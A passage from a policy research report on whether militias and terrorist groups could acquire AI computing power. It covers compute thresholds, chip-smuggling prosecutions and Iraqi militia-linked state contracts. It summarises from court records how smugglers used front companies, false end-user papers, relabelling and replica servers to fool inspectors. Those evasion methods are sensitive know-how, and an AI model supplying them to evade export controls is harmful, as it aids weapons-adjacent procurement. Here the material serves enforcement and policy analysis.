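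For a small user, the site limits matter more than the training limits. A group that only runs downloaded models would exceed Scher and co-authors' site limit with 24 H100s, but not with a single eight-chip server. Scher and co-authors also propose banning further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, which is over 2,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning job described above.

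The proposals also assume that states join and declare their chips. A host government that tolerates a militia's company might leave the company's servers out of its declaration.

### Why the same capability needs less compute over time

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

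That spread greatly affects how long a threshold stays useful. Going from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²³ is a hundredfold reduction, or about 6.6 halvings. At the central estimate, the company with 100 H100s could achieve a capability that first required a run at the EU threshold after nearly four and a half years. At the ends of the interval, it would take just under three years or nearly eight.

Even the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments, together with gains reported in the wider literature, account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size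 of the run. Someone training at 10²³ FLOP would therefore have gained less than the overall estimate implies.

Open-weight models matter more here because someone else has already trained them. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one top-end gaming GPU matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag is probably longer, because the estimate relies on benchmarks and developers may tune small models to do well on them. On 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, by CSIS's count, though many are variants of one another. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how Islamic State adopts technology, single out open-source models as an issue counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

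Lowering a training threshold as algorithms improve would bring more developers under the rule before they publish, including many harmless ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that enforcement gets more expensive as more actors become able to break an agreement.

### Skills, data and money

Many terrorism researchers doubt that a lack of computing power holds armed groups back. CSIS describes terrorist groups as cautious organisations that work under pressure and with few technical specialists. Experiments expose them to surveillance, and a failed one wastes scarce resources. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, so a group has to compare any spending on AI with methods that already work. CSIS expects such groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source models instead of developing their own.

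According to the UN Security Council document, both Al-Qaida and Islamic State have been appealing to cyber experts to join them. This suggests that they don't have enough experts. But a group can acquire skills suddenly. In August 2025 an established hacker group, Cyber Jihad Movement, pledged allegiance to Al-Qaida's de facto leader, Sayf al-Adl.

Data mainly constrains training and fine-tuning. A propaganda office can adapt a model using years of its own material, but a group that wanted a model for military intelligence would need labelled images or intercepted messages, which are harder to collect. Brookings expects good data, and the ability to separate it from worthless AI output, to become the most valuable asset for militants and criminals.

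Money is the weakest part of the case, at least for the richest groups. JNIM, Al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, reportedly received about $50 million for a single hostage in 2025. At list prices, that would buy around 1,400 H100s in complete servers, if the group could find a seller. By contrast, Islamic State's Khorasan branch reportedly lost access to about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after several arrests, which would have bought fewer than three H100s at the same prices.

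Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, challenges the argument about skills. He holds that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, and that advanced models are beginning to supply some of the expertise that attackers lack. There is still little evidence of a large effect. Klein, a researcher at Moonshot, which works against online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI "causally creating more terrorists", although it may speed up a person's path towards violence.

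Klempner worries about access to a capable model, which a chatbot account or one server can provide. So both sides of the dispute are compatible with very low compute use. If groups lack skills, as CSIS argues, they will stay with commercial services and downloaded models, where there is the least hardware to find. That small amount of hardware matters more if Klempner is right.

A state sponsor could change how much compute a non-state actor uses by supplying both engineers and machines. CSIS considers Iran capable of giving its partners AI support for propaganda, cyber operations and finding vulnerable targets. It also expects sponsors to be careful about handing over advanced systems, because an armed group might develop capabilities its sponsor didn't expect or want.

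## How do chips and cloud access reach users who are not meant to have them?

In the best-documented cases, smugglers got AI chips to buyers in China by ordering through front companies, lying about who would use the hardware, and shipping it through third countries. No armed group is named as a buyer in the main public cases. But so many chips are smuggled that the hundred or so such a group might want would be a tiny share of the total.

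### Front companies and false destinations

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four US cases filed since November 2025 and finds the same three steps in each. A front company buys the chips, its paperwork names a false user, and a broker in Southeast Asia forwards the chips to China. The scheme takes little technical skill and works as long as the supplier and customs officers believe the documents.

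The smallest of the four cases involves Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that prosecutors say never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people who allegedly received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through Malaysia and Thailand. Dennis reports that agents stopped another 50 H200s, but when the charges were new, Maruccia wrote in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that those chips had reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, so investigators have uncovered at least one scheme about as small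 as a militia's might be.

Transit countries are useful to smugglers when exports to them need no licence. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't need a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the servers left the United States. Lui first appeared in court on 1 October 2026, and the charges remain allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a case in which Thailand was the transit country and three people are accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company. The November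 2026 rule requires licences for exports to all three countries, but a smuggler could switch to one that it doesn't cover.

### The Houston case

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. He bought them through his company, Hao Global, which the local US attorney called a shell with virtually no assets.

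The Wire China, a business magazine, traced the scheme through court documents. Hsu bought from Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware. He told its compliance staff that the first batch was for an American user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The batch cost $10.8 million and consisted of 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. A courier flew it from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without trouble.

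Hsu next ordered 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. After that, Hsu began using warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators say the chips then left for Canada, declared as adapters.

A tip exposed the network in May 2025, when agents learned of pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and secretly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and somebody connected to the buyer paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Agents were waiting when three lorries came to collect the chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that BIS should be able to reward informants.

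Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial when The Wire China reported on the case in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse Gong of running the relabelling and Yuan of organising an inspection of the chips before the ransom payment.

Hsu set out to buy $160 million worth of chips, but prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, says 1,776 chips reached China. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation.

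### The Super Micro case

The largest American case concerns servers widely believed to come from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer that is not a defendant. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse the manufacturer's co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a broker, Willy Sun, of directing a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use. The Southeast Asian company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

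The headline figure is the value of everything the intermediary bought so, as in the Houston case, it covers more than the proven or even the alleged deliveries. Prosecutors give a specific minimum for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers when it inspected the intermediary's stock in August 2025, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines were already gone. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared in December for a Commerce Department inspection, with serial-number stickers swapped to match. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an earlier report, from December 2024, about smugglers who copied serial numbers before inspections. Inspectors who only count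 machines and read labels can miss this deception, but switching on a few servers would expose replicas that don't work.

Prosecutors also said the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A supplier could have checked for this simpler warning sign by comparing the order with the customer's floor space and electricity supply. The check would be much less useful for a small order, since almost any business has room for one server.

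Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026, requires him to give prosecutors information on request. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes the general account of the scheme more credible, but the accusations against the other two are still untested. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the intermediary as a Thai corporation and the recipient as Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers.

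### Seizures in Malaysia and charges in Taiwan

Malaysian customs found chips passing through Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), which the shipper had declared as "computer components". On 15 October they found another 30, worth RM49.5 million, described as "electronic components". The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that officials link at least five cases, worth more than RM100 million in total, to one syndicate.

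Both shipments were bound for another Asian country without the permit Malaysia requires for onward shipment. Officials declined to name the origin or final destination of the October shipment, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). China seems the most likely destination, but this is a guess. Customs had called in a Malaysian firm to help with the investigation, and AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* found no reports of arrests as of 28 October.

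In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, had entered China.

### Rented and stolen access

There are few court records about compute rental, partly because it was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes Chinese customers' use of foreign data centres.

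A cloud company can also serve as cover for diverting hardware, because it has an ordinary reason to import chips in bulk. The main suspected example is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company. Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show where they went.

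Criminals also use other people's accounts. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to run hosted language models, which could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group, accusing it of using customers' stolen access keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. These incidents are a closer precedent for criminal networks than the chip cases, because the suspected users were criminals rather than companies short of hardware.

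A stolen cloud account requires no front company or chip shipment, and the provider's records list an innocent customer as the user. The victim eventually sees the bill, though, and the provider can cancel the credentials immediately. An intruder could translate documents or fine-tune a small model before that happens, but would struggle to keep a service running for months.

### How many chips have reached China?

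Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. This is a 90% confidence interval with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. Since nobody can count the chips directly, Epoch AI estimates the quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

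Allegations in indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate and adjusts individual cases further, because some chips may never have reached China. The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI puts this share at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and one million at 10%.

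The second method starts with the sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal:

smuggled chips ≈ number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The supporting evidence is patchy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was probably unreliable. Allen's testimony cites interviews by The Information with eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

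Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with random values from these ranges. The supply-chain method gives a median of about 530,000 and the seller method about 700,000. Averaging the two produces a narrower range than either alone. The narrower range is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but five cases appear in the evidence for both, so it may be somewhat too narrow.

The supply-chain estimate also depends heavily on two cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. If most of Megaspeed's chips were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the low end of the range would look more plausible.

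Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. Countries sometimes classify the same goods differently or disagree about their origin, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

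The table compares the estimates with the quantities in individual cases and the small sites discussed earlier. The Houston seizure figure assumes Hsu's average price of about $23,000 per chip. The Malaysian figure assumes eight chips per server, with each chip equal to 1 to 2.3 H100s.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| **Epoch AI's estimate, high end** | 1,600,000 |
| **Epoch AI's estimate, median** | 660,000 |
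| **Epoch AI's estimate, low end** | 290,000 |
| **All public allegations, 2024–2025** | About 282,000 |
| **Seized in the Houston operation** | About 2,200 |
| **Hao Global chips that reached China** | 1,776 |
| **Malaysia's June and October seizures** | About 800 to 1,900 |
| **Alleged Janford exports of A100s** | 126 |
| **A militia-linked company's 100 H100s** | 100 |
| **One eight-chip server** | 8 |

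The Houston and Malaysian seizures total at most about 4,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.4% of Epoch AI's low estimate and 0.6% of its median, and Malaysia made its seizures after the period the estimate covers. Some seizures may never have become public, so the true share could be higher. Even so, authorities seem much better at discovering smuggling afterwards than at stopping shipments. As Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. A group that buys once and keeps the chips would leave no such series of deals for investigators to find.

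### Could an armed group use the same routes?

If 290,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over two years, the average flow was nearly 400 a day, or about 100 every six hours. A group could get 100 of them without suppliers or customs officers becoming any more careless.

Investigative reporters have documented small deals. Epoch AI's list includes two of these, involving a student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. Other journalists found sellers who handled dozens of chips a month. Large orders can attract checks that small ones avoid. A $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Large schemes also involve more people who might talk, and the group chat for the Houston relabelling had 20 to 30 members.

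But whether an armed group can get smuggled chips also depends on where the sellers are, whom they will supply and what they charge. Most sellers are in China, where they can advertise openly and commercial customers can find them. A group in Libya or Lebanon would need a willing broker and a way to ship the hardware on from China. Some brokers who sell to Chinese technology companies would refuse a designated terrorist group because the legal risk is much greater, but others might never ask who the customer was. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so 100 H100s in complete servers would cost about $5 million to $7 million. Only the richer groups could afford that, and many would find renting easier.

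Nvidia argues that smuggled hardware is a poor basis for a data centre. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that "we do not provide any support or repairs for restricted products". This is a disadvantage for a developer training on thousands of chips, because hardware failures can repeatedly interrupt the work. It matters less to a group running a downloaded model on one server, because the group could use the server until it broke and then buy another. Nvidia also has an interest in making smuggling look impractical, and buyers in China have paid high prices despite the lack of support.

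Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, thinks schemes like the Houston one are too small to build clusters for the most advanced AI development, but that their chips may still go to research institutions or military users who need smaller clusters. Nvidia responds that China's military has more than enough domestic chips, but that argument doesn't apply to an armed group in a country with no AI chip industry.

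No militant buyer appears in these cases, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. American investigators have concentrated on China, and even there they often don't establish what happened to the hardware. Prosecutors did not say what the Houston chips were used for, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. The Justice Department's announcement of that case also mentions unnamed "other destinations" besides China and Hong Kong. But the lack of cases may reflect a lack of demand, since most armed groups need little hardware.

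## How do armed groups gain technology through a state that tolerates them?

In Iraq, armed groups have gained technology through official contracts. A company controlled by a US-designated militia won work on the national fibre-optic network, and a state company agreed to supply American satellite equipment to the Popular Mobilisation Forces (PMF), the official umbrella for Iraq's militias. The satellite deal is the closest documented parallel to a ministry passing AI hardware to an armed group. There seems to be no public case involving AI accelerators, in Iraq or in neighbouring countries where armed groups hold similar power.

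### A company for the militias

The PMF grew out of the mobilisation against Islamic State in 2014 and later became part of Iraq's security forces. Many of its factions kept their own commanders and funding, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq to place armed factions' weapons under state control*. The most influential faction is Kata'ib Hizballah, which the United States has listed as a terrorist organisation since 2009. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran's Global Terrorist Proxy Network* puts the Iraqi government's funding for the PMF at more than $2.6 billion a year. A hundred H100s in complete servers would cost about 0.13% of that, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle to buying them, even if salaries take nearly the whole budget.

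Iraqi militia leaders had wanted their own conglomerate since at least 2018. International pressure and opposition within the government stopped two attempts, but on 28 November 2022 a new prime minister, Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, announced the creation of the Muhandis General Company. It is named after Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kata'ib Hizballah, who died in an American airstrike in 2020. The company can work in construction, engineering, agriculture and industry, much like the contracting arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

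The Iraqi state owns the company, but U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Iran-Backed Militia Groups Threatening the Safety of Americans* identifies the person in control as Abu Fadak, a Kata'ib Hizballah leader who is also chief of staff of the PMF's governing commission. A supplier who looked up the majority owner would have found the Iraqi government.

The Treasury put the company under terrorism sanctions on 9 October 2025, nearly three years after its creation. Until then, a supplier searching the sanctions list for the company's name would have found nothing. Its general manager, Falah al-Fayyadh, who also chairs the PMF, was already under American sanctions for human rights abuses, so a supplier who screened managers as well would have had a warning.

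### Two contracts approved in a day

Most of what outsiders know about the company's telecommunications work comes from leaked contracts and letters, analysed in a November 2025 study of militias in the Iraqi telecommunications sector. On 23 April 2024 the communications minister, Hiyam al-Yassiri, sent the cabinet a letter marked "extremely urgent", asking it to exempt two fibre-optic contracts from the normal contracting rules. The cabinet agreed the same day, although its staff usually need at least a week to put a request on the agenda. In the letter, she cited rising demand for internet access but did not explain the urgency.

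The first contract, signed on 25 November 2024 and worth about $12 million, covers repairs and extensions to the existing network on 25 routes in 10 governorates. It gives the company access to the underground vaults that hold the cables along major roads. The second, signed on 18 December and worth about $24 million, is for a new alternate network in Baghdad and the north and east of the country. Its parts list suggests about 1,150 km of new cable. Before these contracts, a state telecommunications company had laid all of Iraq's new fibre.

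The ministry then took seven months to sign the first contract. So the rush happened at the stage when competitors might have bid or officials might have objected, which is more suspicious than if the whole project had moved quickly.

The study's author obtained five sets of documents from contacts in the telecommunications sector, Iraqi intelligence and the prime minister's office. Four experts from the same circles compared the stamps, signatures and layout with those of genuine documents. This comparison makes forgery less likely, but it cannot show how the company carried out the work. The author also relies on interviews with unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to damage rivals. *The Atlantic* published an investigation a few weeks earlier, but it used three of the same contracts, so it is only partly independent.

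The study treats it as suspicious that the cabinet's published decisions omit the two contracts. However, the supporting footnote cites meetings in April 2025, a year after the approval. The date may be a misprint, but the footnote as published doesn't support the claim.

### The ministry's reply

The Communications Ministry rejected *The Atlantic*'s report on 31 October 2025. The New Region's *Iraq dismisses Iranian surveillance fears after awarding key contract to PMF-affiliated firm* (2025) summarises the ministry's statement, which describes the Muhandis General Company as a government-owned, PMF-affiliated firm that Iraqi law allows to bid for public work. Iran International's *Iraq defends telecom deal with company tied to militias aligned with Iran* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that the contract "has no connection with the management of Iraq's communications network".

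The reply confirms that the ministry knew of the company's ties to the PMF when it gave the company a contract, which is the most important fact in the leaked papers about the existing network. But the ministry says it also invited offers from companies under two other ministries, while the study describes an award without competitive bids. Both accounts could be partly true if the ministry obtained its exemption and then asked a few state firms for offers, though private companies would still have had no chance to bid.

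They also disagree about what the contract allows the company to do. The New Region reports the ministry's assurance that only ministry employees operate the network equipment. The study treats physical access as the greater concern, because someone who can open a cable vault can tap the line without operating the network. According to its interviews, PMF units had previously tapped lines to steal bandwidth and resell it. Nobody has published evidence that the Muhandis General Company used its contracts this way, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

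A militia's company that only constructed the building for a ministry's data centre would gain no computing time from it. If the company also had a long maintenance contract and keys to the server room, it could put its own machines in an empty rack, and the ministry could still truthfully say that its employees ran the official machines.

The fibre contracts had formal approval, so only a later use outside their terms could count as tacitly permitted.

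### Satellite equipment for the PMF

On 28 November 2024 al-Fayyadh signed a contract for Al-Salam, a state company under the Communications Ministry, to supply satellite communications at the PMF's headquarters for about $832,000. The attached equipment list includes American-made Kymeta U8 terminals, which are antennas that connect a site or vehicle to the internet by satellite. Most of the other equipment is also American or European.

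According to the study, the manufacturer probably sold the terminals in good faith, believing that the ministry would use them. If so, passing them to the PMF would defeat the purpose of the end-user conditions, even though every document the seller saw named a legitimate government buyer. However, the published evidence consists only of a contract to supply the equipment, without shipping records or proof of delivery. The end-user statement is also unpublished, so it is unclear exactly what the ministry promised and to whom.

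Al-Salam also approves licences for satellite terminals in Iraq. A foreign seller who asked the responsible Iraqi authority to confirm the end user might therefore have received an answer from the company supplying the PMF.

At list prices, $832,000 would buy almost three H100 servers with eight chips each. That is enough to run a large open-weight model, so a transfer of this size would matter if it involved AI hardware. Such an order would probably attract more attention from Washington, because accelerators for Baghdad need an American export licence. Once delivered, however, the servers would be easier to keep running than satellite terminals, which the satellite operator can disconnect, because a server with a downloaded model needs no outside service.

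A second case suggests that Iraqi officials have also used militia-linked buyers for their own purchases. In 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Ain Al-Iraq, a procurement company affiliated with the PMF's governing commission. According to the announcement, the Iraqi government used the firm in deals with Russia, Iran and China for defence components, and the firm's networks were involved in an attempt to buy American defence goods. The announcement doesn't include the underlying evidence or the outcome of the attempt. If a firm like this ordered servers, an honest seller could easily mistake the whole order for state business, because some of the firm's government customers would be real.

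### Four kinds of arrangement

The Iraqi cases and two neighbouring ones suggest four ways in which an armed group could get computing hardware or a place to run it. The last column is an inference from these precedents.

| Arrangement | Precedent | Records | How it could work with a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract with an affiliated company** | The Muhandis General Company's fibre contracts | Cabinet approval, signed contract, parts list, payments, subcontracts | The company builds or maintains a state site and keeps access to the server room. |
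| **Captured regulator** | Iraq's Communications and Media Commission | Board appointments, licences, instructions to companies | A friendly company gets permits to import equipment and operate a site. |
| **Ministry purchase for a militia** | The PMF's satellite contract | The foreign seller's invoice and end-user statement; a separate agreement between the state body and the militia | The ministry gets an export licence for servers and then hands them over. |
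| **Territory outside state control** | Houthi-run Yemen; Hezbollah's private network in Lebanon | Few state records; papers held by foreign sellers, shippers and banks; the group's own files | The group builds a site without permits from the recognised government. |

Contracts with an affiliated company leave the most written records. A parts list for a data centre would show servers, cooling units and electrical equipment, which investigators could compare with export licences. Subcontractors are likely to leave fewer records. The U.S. Treasury says the Muhandis General Company uses subcontracting to divert money from government contracts. The Treasury's 50% rule would not automatically cover an independent subcontractor that shares its income with the militia.

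When a ministry buys for a militia, the foreign seller's papers name the ministry, while the agreement to pass on the goods stays inside the country. Each set of documents can look normal by itself. The strongest evidence would be a match between them, such as the same server model and quantity, or the same serial numbers. Outsiders learned of the PMF's satellite contract only because somebody leaked the domestic documents.

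### A regulator on the group's side

A captured regulator is harder to recognise, because its documents are genuine. Under al-Sudani, all six board members of Iraq's Communications and Media Commission came from Shia Islamist parties, and one had been a spokesman for the political office of Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq, another militia under US sanctions. A foreign supplier that treats a licence from the commission as independent confirmation would be trusting people with political ties to the groups it wants to avoid, although party membership doesn't prove that a board member takes orders from a militia.

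Iraq's plan for a national 5G mobile network shows how a regulator can help a favoured company. The regulator reportedly told existing operators to let the new company use their towers, although none of them had been able to bid for the 5G licence. Vodafone lent its brand and was to advise, which made the project look like an ordinary foreign investment, but the study argues that the deal was structured around two local firms, Enkidu and Atlas.

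In October 2025 an Iraqi judge put the project on hold. The company had not answered the judiciary's standard questions about a telecommunications project, including where its servers would be. A state that tolerates armed groups can still have officials who enforce its rules, and asking where the servers are would be the right way to investigate a hidden data centre.

Ownership is another problem. The study cites corporate records that list a brother of al-Fayyadh as a large shareholder in Atlas. Iraqi businesspeople, politicians and intelligence officials told the researcher that the same man also controls Enkidu and an internet company called Supercell. The study calls this a hypothesis that needs further testing, based partly on the firms sharing an accountant and a legal adviser. Yet Middle East Forum's *Can Iran's Strategic Capture of Iraq's Telecommunications be Reversed?*, an opinion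 article just as hostile to the militias, recommends Supercell as an alternative to companies the militias have infiltrated.

On 19 November 2026, the Communications Ministry signed a contract with Supercell Group and Flag Telecom for a new cable to carry international traffic across Iraq, according to Alsumaria's *الاتصالات توقع عقداً مع شركتين لإنشاء كابل ضوئي جديد (ترانزيت)* (2026). A cloud provider or server manufacturer with Supercell as a customer would find that two informed critics of the militias contradict each other about the company. A know-your-customer check could not settle the matter from public sources, and treating the allegation as proven would be unfair.

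### Territory the state does not control

Where an armed group governs territory itself, there may be no separate state official whose tolerance it needs. After the Houthis captured Sanaa in 2014, they took over the telecommunications ministry and all the public and private providers in their part of Yemen. Their income from the sector is estimated at around $150 million a year. A foreign company that deals with a ministry in Sanaa is dealing with the Houthis, even if the ministry's letterhead looks official.

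In Lebanon, Hezbollah has its own fibre-optic network, which the state cannot access, but it also influences the ministry and regulator that run the public network. If the government took no action against a server room on the private network, outsiders might be unable to tell whether it was tolerating the site or lacked the power to close it.

Domestic records are least useful in such areas, because the group can issue its own permits and run its own power supply. Investigators would have to rely more on foreign sellers, shippers and banks, or on people who leave the group. International connections may also help, because even a private network needs a satellite link or a cross-border cable to serve users abroad. A group that runs a model only for its own staff could do without one.

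### Toleration can change

Iraqi governments have differed in what they allow. Mustafa al-Kadhimi's government (2020–2022) stopped Kata'ib Hizballah from laying its own cable from the Iranian border towards Najaf and Karbala. The next government gave the fibre contracts to the PMF's company.

The current prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, has been more confrontational. In June 2026 the ruling alliance asked him to bring all weapons under state control. Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq announced steps to comply, but Kata'ib Hizballah refused, according to Shafaq News. In November al-Zaidi ordered Iraq's Defence Industries Commission to deal directly with manufacturers, to cut out intermediaries that reportedly fund armed factions (Arab News, *Al-Zaidi targets 'intermediary companies' in defense industry contracts*, 2026). If officials follow the order, it could close off the kind of route Ain Al-Iraq offered,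 but a ministry could still buy equipment directly and pass it on.

Al-Zaidi also announced that Kata'ib Hizballah holds investments worth billions of dinars and millions of dollars, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Zaidi Intensifies Confrontation with Armed Factions* (2026). His announcement is good evidence that the government knows about the group's businesses, but weaker evidence that the government can close them, since the group still has its weapons.

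The Muhandis General Company's future is unclear. Baghdad rejected the American sanctions against it. Shafaq News' *PMF bills near Parliament after US-opposed provisions removed* reports, citing only one unnamed source, that drafters have dropped clauses about the company from a bill on the PMF's legal status. Removing the clauses would not dissolve the company or cancel its contracts.

Iraq is also looking beyond American suppliers. In October 2026, a state telecommunications company signed a memorandum with Huawei to develop communications and IT infrastructure, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq signs Huawei deal to develop digital infrastructure*. The memorandum is not an order for AI chips. But if a ministry bought Chinese accelerators and passed some to a militia, investigators would probably have no American licence application to start from.

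### Are there any known militia-linked AI data centres?

As of early December 2026, no public report seems to identify an AI data centre owned, run or used by a militia in Iraq, Lebanon, Yemen, Libya or Sudan. The closest match is in the November 2025 study, which briefly recommends closer scrutiny of Huawei's links to data centres used by the PMF and the Iraqi prime minister's office. The study doesn't give their locations or sizes, or mention AI accelerators. An ordinary data centre may hold only payroll files, email and video recordings.

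Iraq has several new projects that could eventually contain AI hardware:

- The Baghdad Digital Hub opened in November 2026 to store data locally and serve government institutions, according to Lee (2026), in *Baghdad Digital Data Centre Opens*. Its developer is a local company called Ankido. The name could be another spelling of Enkidu, the firm in the 5G project, but there is no confirmation that they are the same company.
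- A private company, T964, is building a data centre in Baghdad that could grow to 12 MW. Lee (2026), in *Schneider Electric Partners with T964 for New Baghdad Data Centre*, describes it as the country's first commercial site designed to the Tier III reliability standard.
- A body under the Communications Ministry has an agreement with Sloka Partners to plan, equip and operate a state data centre (MEED's *Sloka Partners to support Iraqi state data centre project* (2026)).
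- The Communications and Media Commission has discussed a national AI infrastructure with the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Lee (2026), in *Plan for National AI Infrastructure in Iraq*.

None of these reports connects a project to an armed group, but the T964 site gives an idea of the records that a normal data centre creates. Schneider Electric, a French company, is supplying the power and cooling systems. The developer plans several independent internet connections and wants the site to meet the standards of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. A militia that built a comparable site would have to deceive many of these suppliers or find substitutes for them, but one that rented space would create far fewer records of its own. A hundred H100s would need a little over 1% of the 12 MW, and the foreign suppliers would have no particular reason to know whose servers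 they were cooling.

Iraq's limited infrastructure makes a large secret AI site less plausible. Shafaq News' *Digital leap, analog floor* reports that the power still cuts out on most summer afternoons, and a spokesman for the communications regulator says the country needs investment in data centres and cloud computing. A militia could run a few servers on a generator, but a site of several megawatts would need fuel deliveries and specialist staff. Iraq also has fewer legitimate AI servers to divert or hide among, which should make an unusual import easier to notice.

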